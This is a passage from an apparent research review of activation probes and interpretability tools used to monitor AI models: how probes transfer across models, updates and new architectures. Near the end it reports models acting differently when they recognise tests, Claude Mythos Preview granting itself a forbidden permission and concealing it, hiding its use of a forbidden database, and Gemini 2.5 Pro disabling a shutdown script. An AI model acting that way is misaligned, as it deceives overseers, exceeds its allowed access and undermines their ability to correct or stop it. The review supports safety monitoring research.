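The results do not depend heavily on the exact anchors. They changed little between 100 and 400 anchors. In another test, the researchers matched anchors across models using only the distances between them, without knowing the correct pairs. They matched 21% correctly, compared with 0.2% by chance, and the probes still kept more than 90% of their AUROC.

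The losses look worse at a fixed false-positive rate. With a threshold that flags 10% of safe replies, which is far too many for real traffic, an anchored probe on its own model caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails replies, while the best-looking probe from another model caught about 64%. On Toxic-chat, the share fell from 66% to 53%. Even these figures depend on setting the threshold from the new model's own scores.

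Bakker and Louizos also changed the data and the model together. Probes trained on MATH scored 0.705 on another model's answers to GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. An ordinary probe that stayed on its own model scored 0.630 after the same change of data. When the data changed from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, the transferred probe scored only 0.651. Bakker and Louizos suspected that the BeaverTails anchors didn't cover Toxic-chat well. Mixing anchors from both datasets helped the probe catch more unsafe replies in that direction, but lowered the average AUROC over both directions.

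These tests don't cover the properties that most need white-box monitoring. Llama Guard assigned the safety labels by reading text, so a developer could run it on the text of any new model, though this would take more computing than a probe. It is unknown whether a probe for an unstated intention would transfer to a new model.

### When the new model had the information but the probe failed

Most of the loss in probe performance on TruthfulQA came from Llama 3.2 3B, which answered only 56% of the two-option questions correctly. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe trained on its own activations still worked well. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, probes carried over better to models that answered more accurately (rank correlation 0.98).

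Probes showed a similar pattern when transferred between models of different sizes. A probe trained on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.948 on Llama 3.1 70B, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. A probe trained on the 70B model scored only 0.505 on the 1B model, but the 1B model's own probe reached only 0.682, so there was less signal to detect. This asymmetry suits developers, who usually replace a model with a better one and could collect labels on a small model to save compute.

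A failure on a capable model is more worrying. Trivia probes carried over very well to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, which was outside the original pools, averaging 0.944 for the correct option. But the MATH probe scored 0.524 on it, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own activations. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network. This may explain the failure, but other differences could too.

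The safety probes also did worse on models outside the pool. On Toxic-chat they scored 0.876 on OLMo 3 7B, but 0.726 on Gemma 3 12B, whose own probe reached 0.869. On BeaverTails they scored 0.575 on GPT-OSS, compared with 0.852 for its own probe. The GPT-OSS estimate is very noisy because only 1.5% of the model's replies were unsafe, about three in a test set of 200.

Bakker and Louizos leave predicting these failures to future work. The accuracy pattern doesn't help before deployment, because measuring accuracy takes labels. To find out whether a transferred probe works, a developer needs labelled examples from the new model, and those examples would be much of what is needed to train a new probe. This limits how much labelling the method can save.

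### Learned maps between models

Another approach is to learn a map from the new model's activations to the old model's. In the three-number example, a map that swaps the first and third coordinates turns (1, 1, 2.5) back into (2.5, 1, 1), which the old probe scores 4, as before. Unlike anchors, a map can also undo stretching.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such maps between a smaller model $A$ and a larger model $B$ from the same family. Each map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. One map, $T_\uparrow$, goes from $A$ to $B$, and the other, $T_\downarrow$, goes back. They train both on ordinary text to minimise

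$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\rVert^2.$$

The first two terms penalise bad translations. The other two, with weight $\alpha$, penalise a round trip that doesn't return to its starting point.

Chen and colleagues then mapped activations from Pythia 160M, a small research model, to the even smaller Pythia 70M. On average over eight tasks, a probe trained on the 70M model was about as accurate on the translated activations as a probe trained on the 160M model itself. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't transfer as well. A transferred SAE was better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can only use as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Starting from the transferred SAE still cut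 the compute needed to train an SAE for the larger model by 30–50%.

Models of different sizes in the same family share training data, which should make translation between them easier. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested translation between models from different companies, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted each map on 12,800 unlabelled neutral texts and moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models. The moved probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probes. If the new model's own probe scores 0.97, for example, a moved probe would score 0.88 to 0.93.

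This measure overstates how well probes transfer when scores are near the maximum. The transferred probes kept 65–79% of the separation between the two classes' scores, measured in standard deviations. The maps explained 48–70% of the variation in activations for neutral text, but only 13–47% for the texts used to test the probes. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change behaviour, mostly transferred less well than probes.

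### One monitor with an adapter for each model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a single monitor for several models. Their system, ACT-ViT, takes the activations from every layer and token of an answer and treats them like an image, with layers as rows and tokens as columns. It shrinks this grid to a fixed size. A small adapter for each model, a single matrix, then converts the activations into a common format, and a network shared by all models predicts whether the answer is wrong.

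To test ACT-ViT on an unfamiliar model, the researchers trained it on two of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze the shared network, and trained only a new adapter for the third. ACT-ViT did better than ordinary probes in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.067 AUROC. But most of this advantage probably came from reading the whole answer at every layer, because a version trained from scratch on one model and one dataset did about as well. Training the adapter also needs labelled examples from the new model, which the other two methods don't require.

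| Method | What it needs from the new model | Labels from the new model | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored probe (Bakker and Louizos) | Activations for 300 to 600 anchors | No | Several companies, mostly 3 to 20 billion parameters |
| Learned map (Chen and colleagues) | Activations for many ordinary texts, paired with the old model's | No | Different sizes within one family |
| Learned map (Sadeghi and Becker) | Activations for 12,800 neutral texts, paired with the old model's | No | Three companies, 8 to 12 billion parameters |
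| Shared monitor (Bar-Shalom and colleagues) | Activations for labelled answers | Yes | Three companies, 7 to 8 billion parameters |

Nobody has compared all three approaches on the same models and tasks. Anchors have a practical advantage when the two models belong to different organisations. The probe's developer can hand over the probe and the anchor texts, and the new model's operator can do the rest without sharing the model's activations.

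### Do capable models converge?

All these methods rely on separately trained models organising information in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, despite differences in architecture, training data and even the type of input, such as text or images.

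Researchers usually test the hypothesis by running the same inputs through two models and measuring how similarly each model represents every pair of inputs. They then compare the two sets of similarities. A narrower test checks only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence of convergence between models' representations as overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what they are converging to. The main critique is *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that similarity scores can rise simply because the models are larger or because researchers compare more layers. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected for this using scores from randomly matched inputs, the growth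 in overall similarity with model size largely disappeared. Agreement about nearest neighbours kept growing, so larger models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together but not on how far apart inputs are.

The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting the highest score across many layers can remove the growth in overall similarity, so the critics' result isn't enough to tell whether models converge overall.

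*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common similarity measure. Some of the similarity between models must therefore come from their shared architecture, which is awkward for the strong version of the convergence claim. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and on the hard problems that they got wrong.

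If that is right, a probe for something in the user's request should carry over better than a probe for the model's own plans. Bakker and Louizos's results only partly fit this. A probe for whether a model's own solution was correct didn't carry over to GPT-OSS, but a probe for the option a model was about to pick carried over almost perfectly. That may be an easy case, since the choice is a single letter that the model is about to write.

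### What ordinary updates do to a probe

Developers also update models without replacing them, and may leave the old probes in place. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B for four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and reran the unchanged probes. Some updates only stored the weights at lower precision (quantisation). Others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample.

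| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

How often the updates damaged a probe depended on what it detected. Over all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Probes for personal information may have done worst partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove it from text. AUROC also did not show all of the damage. For harmful requests, the median loss in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

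The updated models usually still represented the information that the probes detected, but along a different direction. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new versions, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the translated activations to the old probe. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original AUROC.

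Other updates barely affected probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (here, further training on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger R1 model). The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 across two sets of test prompts.

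The three-number example shows why a rotation of this size can be fairly harmless. The honest and deceptive averages score 5 points apart. If the direction between them rotated by 35 degrees and nothing else changed, the old probe would still put them 5 × cos 35°, or about 4.1 points, apart. The ranking would stay mostly the same, but the old threshold might no longer work. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the probes kept even more of the separation than this calculation predicts. They still flagged 29–42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, a type of error common to many such probes.

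The amount of retraining doesn't explain why some probes survive and others don't. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on XSTest, one of the prompt sets that Tsatsos used. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers read the activations. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and chose a good layer for each model, while Bakker and Louizos read only the last token and averaged their results over six layers, including some early ones.

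After the same fine-tuning, anchored probes that combined the six layers lost at most 0.012 on the 7B model and 0.042 on the 3B model. Anchors alone don't explain this, because anchored probes that read one layer at a time lost as much as 0.13 on the 7B model, more than ordinary probes did. Combining layers therefore seems to matter, but the experiment didn't include an ordinary probe that combined layers for comparison.

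None of these updates aimed to change what a monitor detects. Signals can also weaken when developers train a model against its monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also keep working after some updates. Kissane and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, used an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B to rebuild the activations of the chat version. The chat model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% when the SAE was trained on the chat model itself. But for an early Gemma model, the base SAE rebuilt the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues, also cited by Tsatsos, found that base SAEs were 7–8% worse at rebuilding chat activations across several model families, and that features stayed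 relevant but became active in different patterns. An alarm tied to one feature could therefore start to fire on different text after an update, even if the SAE as a whole still seemed to work.

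## Would the methods survive a change of architecture?

Researchers built nearly all of these methods for transformers that generate one token at a time, and Barez and colleagues warn that many don't directly apply to other designs. How much this matters depends on which assumption a new design breaks. Methods that read the residual stream have mostly worked on other architectures once researchers rebuilt them. Activations that don't correspond to any word are much harder to interpret, and the encouraging results on them come from small models.

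| What the methods assume | A design that breaks it | What fails | What could be adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The residual stream holds what the model is working with | Recurrent models, which also keep a running memory | Tracing circuits through attention | Probes and steering vectors, on the stream or the memory |
| Each activation belongs to a readable token | Diffusion models, and models that reason in activations | Naming a feature from the words it responds to | Probes, and tools that translate a vector into words |
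| The weights stay fixed in use | Systems that keep learning after release | Any probe or threshold that nobody refits | Label-free repairs, rerun after each change |
| People have words for the concepts | Models that outperform people in some field | Labelled examples and written descriptions | Tests of what a feature does to behaviour |

### Models with a running memory

A transformer attends to every earlier token each time it processes a new one, so long texts take a lot of compute. A recurrent model instead keeps a state, a fixed-size summary that it updates at every token. In Mamba, a state-space model, the input determines what the state keeps and discards. RWKV turns a simplified form of attention into a running update.

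Mamba and RWKV, like transformers, add each layer's output to a residual stream, so tools made for transformers can be applied to them. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such tools on models of both kinds with up to 7 billion parameters.

Steering worked slightly less strongly on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba than on a transformer of similar size, changing the probability of a targeted answer by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 on the transformer. Editing Mamba's state also steered the model. Editing both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because changing the stream already changes the state.

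They also tested two "lenses", which turn an activation from the middle of a model into a prediction of the next word:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \mathrm{Norm}(h)\,W_U, \qquad \text{tuned lens}(h) = \text{logit lens}(Ah + b).$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model applies at its last layer to score every word in its vocabulary, and Norm rescales the activation first. The tuned lens adds a correction, $A$ and $b$, learned separately for each layer. On both recurrent designs, it predicted better than the logit lens at every layer and improved with depth, as it does on transformers.

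The probe test is the most relevant to monitoring. The researchers trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes only on prompts containing "Alice", where the models answered truthfully. On Mamba, these probes still found the right answer when Bob appeared, with an AUROC above 0.70 even on questions harder than those they were trained on.

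These tests don't show what the state itself contains. Barez and colleagues list several unanswered questions, including whether states hold concepts in superposition and how to trace causes from one update to the next. Circuit tracing is the hardest method to apply, because a recurrent model blends earlier tokens into one summary, with no direct link from a word back to the word it depends on.

Running memories are now common in widely used models. According to Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B have one. The permission probe in *The Agent Knew* worked on a Qwen 3.8 model of about this size, probably the same one. If so, an ordinary probe worked on a model with mostly recurrent layers.

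Mixture-of-experts models are a smaller change. They replace a layer's MLP with many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses about 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token. The chosen experts still write to the same residual stream, so researchers can attach probes and sparse autoencoders as before. The mathematics probe failed when researchers moved it to GPT-OSS, but a new probe trained on GPT-OSS worked, which is consistent with this. Describing neurons is harder, because a neuron has no value when the router skips its expert. Its description therefore depends partly on which text the router sends to that expert.

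### Text that a model fills in

Diffusion language models start with a passage with some or all of its words masked, then fill in the masked positions over several rounds. A masked position has an activation but no word. *DLM-Scope* (2026) deals with this by training two sparse autoencoders on the same layer, one on only the masked positions and the other on only the visible context, to see how masking changes the features they learn. Researchers could then name a masked-position feature by the word the model eventually writes there.

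A monitor would need further changes. Anthropic's probe scores an answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through. A diffusion model that works on the whole reply in every round has no such halfway point, and its operator would have to decide which round the probe should read. A probe trained on finished text might do badly on early rounds, when most of the words are missing.

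### Reasoning without words

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it generates each token. The Decoder's *Huginn* describes an early example, a model from 2025 that repeats its central block up to 64 times. The same layer produces a different vector on each pass, so a token and a layer no longer identify a single activation. A researcher building a probe has to choose a pass as well as a layer.

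Other models do part of their reasoning without words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the two designs that researchers study most. Coconut feeds the vector from the last layer back in as the next input, without choosing a word. CODI also reasons in vectors, but it is trained to match the activations of a model that writes out its reasoning.

This undermines the usual method of naming a feature by looking at the words that activate it. When a feature is active on Coconut's third vector, there is no word to highlight, only a question before the vector and an answer after it. The standard way of scoring descriptions also fails, because it tests whether a description predicts which words activate the feature.

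Probes have less trouble because they need a label for each case, not a word for each activation. A natural language autoencoder could run on a latent vector, since its input is a vector. But Anthropic trained its version on activations from ordinary text and checked the autoencoder's claims against that text, and these methods don't suit a vector that never corresponded to any text.

### Decoding the latent steps

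Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, studied a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, then each member of the enlarged team recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Using the logit lens, they found 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, but nothing readable at most of the others.

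The researchers then replaced vectors to see whether the model used these numbers. Accuracy didn't change when they swapped in an average vector from other problems with the same intermediate value, but it fell when the average came from problems with different values. When they replaced the fifth vector with one standing for a different number, the model gave the answer implied by that number far more often than after a random replacement, though still not very often. Part of the calculation bypassed the vectors, because when the numbers in the question were obscured, the latent vectors alone restored accuracy to only about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

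Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for entire solutions by searching the ten most likely words at each latent vector for the steps of a known correct one. When the model had answered correctly, they found a solution in 65–93% of cases, depending on the model. Solutions to other problems turned up in only 2–8% of cases, so the search rarely succeeded by chance. But in three of the four models, the vectors mostly held results and not the numbers that went into them. On those models, the search succeeded in just 8–17% of cases when it could not take numbers from the question.

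A real monitor wouldn't have the correct solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also guessed each step from the vectors, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the vector's number changed as it should if the guess was right. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to pass, and in 67% when all three did. On the larger Llama model, Coconut's figures were up to 49 percentage points lower. They could verify chains much less often for wrong answers, so a failure to decode the reasoning could be a useful warning.

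Models don't always need their latent vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with every latent vector removed. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* similarly found that Coconut reached 96.6% accuracy without latent vectors, and found no sign that latent steps hold several lines of reasoning at once. Before decoding latent reasoning, a study has to show that the model needs it.

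*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map can recover written reasoning steps from latent vectors, and calls the vectors faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning. This result may depend on how the models were trained and may not hold for latent reasoning in general. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, and CODI's training rewards it for resembling them. Cywinski and colleagues expect that models trained by reinforcement learning alone, without written examples to copy, may develop more alien representations.

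The evidence from models without such a teacher is mixed. Huginn learned to loop during its original training, and a short project published by BlueDot used the logit lens to show its answers changing from wrong to right over successive passes. But *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* applied probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders to a model that reasons in its internal states, and concluded that standard interpretability tools fail to explain it.

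### Will latent reasoning replace written reasoning?

The experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed about this. People who expect the change point out that a vector of thousands of numbers can carry far more information than a word, so a model loses some whenever it writes a step down. Written reasoning also takes a lot of computation, since many models produce thousands of tokens per question. Theoretical work has identified problems that latent reasoning could handle more efficiently, such as searching many paths through a network in parallel. Huginn did better on mathematics than several open models with twice as many parameters.

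The main argument against a shift from written reasoning to looping is about training. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* notes that models learn to reason in words partly by reading human reasoning, and argues that nobody can yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem. Looping also uses more compute per token, which leaves enough for fewer tokens. Results so far favour reasoning in words, at least in small models. On Dilgren and Wiegreffe's arithmetic problems, a version of Llama 3.2 1B that wrote out its reasoning scored 59.4%, compared with 56.0% for CODI and 35.7% for Coconut.

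Looping the layers of an already trained model doesn't help much either. Digisensus tried dozens of settings on the two Qwen models and found no improvement beyond noise on a broad knowledge test. This is weak evidence about models like Huginn, which learned to use their loops in training.

The argument became public in September 2026, after The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Jakub Pachocki did not deny the looping, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI researchers also told critics they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Fortune (2026).

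Pachocki's defence depends on treating a loop as extra layers. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. A token passes through eight layers of processing, as in an ordinary eight-layer model, and the model does about the same amount of thinking between one written word and the next. This is a good argument against treating every loop as a new danger. It doesn't address the critics' other concern, that a company that gives up some monitorability for performance makes it easier for rivals to do the same.

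Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes tracking the change by estimating how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing anything down, whatever its design. The estimate builds on a definition by Google DeepMind researchers. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. An architectural measure would miss part of the problem, though. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that models do more without written reasoning simply because they get better at predicting text.

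A few people would welcome latent reasoning. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that written reasoning will stop being trustworthy anyway, and that a single vector holding a whole thought is easier to interpret than the many activations behind a written paragraph. The arithmetic results partly support the second claim, because researchers could find an intermediate total in one place. But those vectors left out much of the calculation, and the post acknowledges that no large model of this kind existed to test the idea on.

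### Memory and weights that change in use

Current systems keep most of their long-term memories as text. If a model stored vectors instead, a probe on the residual stream might still react when the model retrieved one, because the contents would enter the model's activations. Someone investigating an incident afterwards would have only the stored vectors, and would need to decode them with the same uncertain tools researchers use on latent reasoning.

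Weights that keep changing would affect every method. A single round of fine-tuning damaged many of the probes Duan tested, and a system that learned from each session would change like this repeatedly, perhaps differently for each user. Duan's label-free repair could run after every change, but the developer would have to keep the earlier version for comparison, and small errors might build up over repeated repairs.

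Taylor recommends measuring this drift before such systems arrive, by checking whether a model's concepts move during reinforcement learning and whether that makes white-box methods harder to train afterwards. Taylor and colleagues also want developers to keep memory in text where possible, and to keep enough logs to reproduce worrying behaviour. Logs matter more when weights change, because an investigator can't replay an incident on a model that has since changed.

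### Concepts without names

UK AISI's Alignment Project asks whether interpretability will work on future models. Some of its questions concern known faults in sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train and can learn features that fail to activate on some of the inputs they should cover. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for French text and another for French recipes. Activating both on a recipe incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating only the second, so the French text feature can fail to activate on recipes. A monitor that relied on that feature would miss them. AISI also asks whether AI agents could use interpretability tools to find odd behaviour in a model and diagnose its cause.

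AISI knows of no earlier work on whether sparse autoencoders would still be useful on models that do much of their reasoning in activations, or on superintelligent systems with concepts that people lack. The experts in *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how common such concepts will be and how much they will matter.

Each method would have a different problem with a concept of this kind. Nobody could label examples of it to train a probe. A sparse autoencoder might find it, but people would have to work out what the feature meant. A natural language autoencoder could only describe it in existing words, and might replace it with the nearest familiar idea.

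The superhuman chess programs that AISI proposes as a test are convenient because a computer can check whether a move is good even when no grandmaster can explain it. Researchers could strengthen or remove an unfamiliar feature, without naming it first, and see whether the program's play changes as they predicted. With models of biological data, AISI's other proposed test, they could compare the models' predictions with laboratory measurements.

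Success in chess would not show that the tools can recognise a dangerous plan, because chess programs have no reason to mislead anyone. However, a monitor may not need to understand everything a model has learned. If a model represents deception much as current models do, a deception probe could work even when operators cannot understand the model's scientific concepts. The probe would fail if the model's representation of deception had also changed, because the probe's training examples would no longer match it.

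## How do research groups propose to make the methods dependable?

Developers already use these methods to audit new models and monitor live traffic, but they treat the results as one source of evidence among several. Research groups disagree about how to make the methods dependable enough for developers to rely on them more. Some try to explain neural networks completely, and others test simple tools on concrete safety problems. The newest strategy is to train large models to interpret activations. All three strategies need better tests, faster software and more people who can try the methods on the strongest models.

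### What developers use now

In 2025, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic compared the model's activations for two prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. Sonnet then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) presents this as a case where the usual way of evaluating a model failed and interpretability researchers fixed it.

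The 8% is less certain than it looks, because steering can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to test recognition. Several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more. The team also couldn't pick the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, since that would have inflated the rate they were measuring. But other evidence suggests that test recognition affects behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert actions became more common when the researchers removed test awareness from a model's written reasoning, and less common when they added it.

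Auditors also use internal methods to work out why a model did something. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview added code to a file to give itself a permission it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the code and described this as tidying up. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and that a tool that puts activations into words described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another test, the model came across the answer to a numerical task in a database it wasn't meant to read. It didn't admit this and gave a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". The tool described the model's internal state as "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability".

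The internal readings supported the suspicion that Mythos Preview knew it was breaking rules. This is weak evidence, because a suspicious reader of the first transcript might have reached the same conclusion, and so might a language model interpreting the activations. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by improper means and had no unrelated goal of its own. The final version seems to behave better.

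Google and Anthropic use probes in production as the first stage of cascades that look for misuse. Anthropic also runs monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind recommends a similar role for probes in detecting scheming and sabotage. A probe would check everything, and AI agents with interpretability tools would investigate the flagged cases to reduce false alarms. The agents would be expensive, but cheaper than human investigators.

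### Explaining networks completely

The main attraction of trying to work out everything a network computes is that it could show researchers which parts produce deception and what activates them. They could then predict when a monitor would fail, and look for the same parts in the next model.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability research to an MRI scanner for AI. A scan would check for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and many other problems. Developers would scan a model, retrain it, and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and bet that a true MRI for AI would arrive within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful AI might come sooner. He supported export controls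 on chips to China partly because democracies could use some of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability.

Circuit tracing provided much of Amodei's evidence. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". But researchers had traced only a few such circuits by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. Researchers had also found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean they had found at most 3% of Sonnet's.

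*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay defending this strategy, argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is actually going on in a model. It also points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously match the model's computation.

Cammarata makes the most optimistic argument, that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts relevant to safety. In extracts from his essay published in thezvi's *I Can See Everything* (2026), he compares the work to a crossword, where each answer narrows down the others. He also finds that larger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. One neuron seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of the letters "pr" and strings of characters in web addresses, until he decoded the strings and found "pr" words. On this view, someone who wants to detect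 deception should map the network first and then look for the parts that contribute to deception. Cammarata calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative", and he published the essay as a working hypothesis with a technical paper to follow.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on this goal for several reasons. Some concepts seem to be spread across layers. Models now reason for thousands of tokens and use tools, choosing each token partly at random, so an explanation of one step covers little of the behaviour. Networks also compensate when a researcher switches off a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. SAEs still fail to reproduce part of each activation, and there is no sign that this error will go away. Networks designed to be interpretable from the start remain too expensive at the scale of leading models.

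The team doesn't rule out that complete explanation could succeed, and describes it as one bet among several. But it has become harder to defend because Anthropic, which made it a central aim, has also moved away from it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's alternative, concedes that slow work with benefits nobody can specify is hard to argue for when safety pressure is high, but still calls the alternative "quietly broken".

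### Judging tools by what they can do

DeepMind's alternative starts with a goal that would matter for future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers then choose a "proxy task" they can measure today, such as suppressing test recognition in a current model and checking how its behaviour changes. They try simple methods first, including prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probes and steering, and develop new ones only if those fail.

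The team's experience with SAEs led it to this approach. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls spending the first half of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations, without learning much about whether they were useful. Testing them on tasks was much more informative, showing that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple probes and steering vectors were better at detecting or changing a known concept. In the later Sonnet audit, too, SAEs did no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" but said that safety needs a portfolio of methods.

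Sometimes the simplest method doesn't use activations. DeepMind studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the mathematics, it always complied. The team no longer believes that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. However, this investigation relied on readable reasoning, which newer models provide less of.

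The main weakness of the approach is that good results on a proxy task may not carry over to the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the task when it stops being informative. This makes mistakes less likely, but researchers can test only on current models, and future ones may differ in ways they haven't anticipated.

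Lindsey's team, by contrast, finds proxy tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research itself. In one project, the researchers set out to learn what the "Assistant" character in a language model is. After a month or two of open-ended work, they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then tested whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful, but thinks its early access to new models and private training records makes open-ended exploration more likely to succeed for it than for most researchers.

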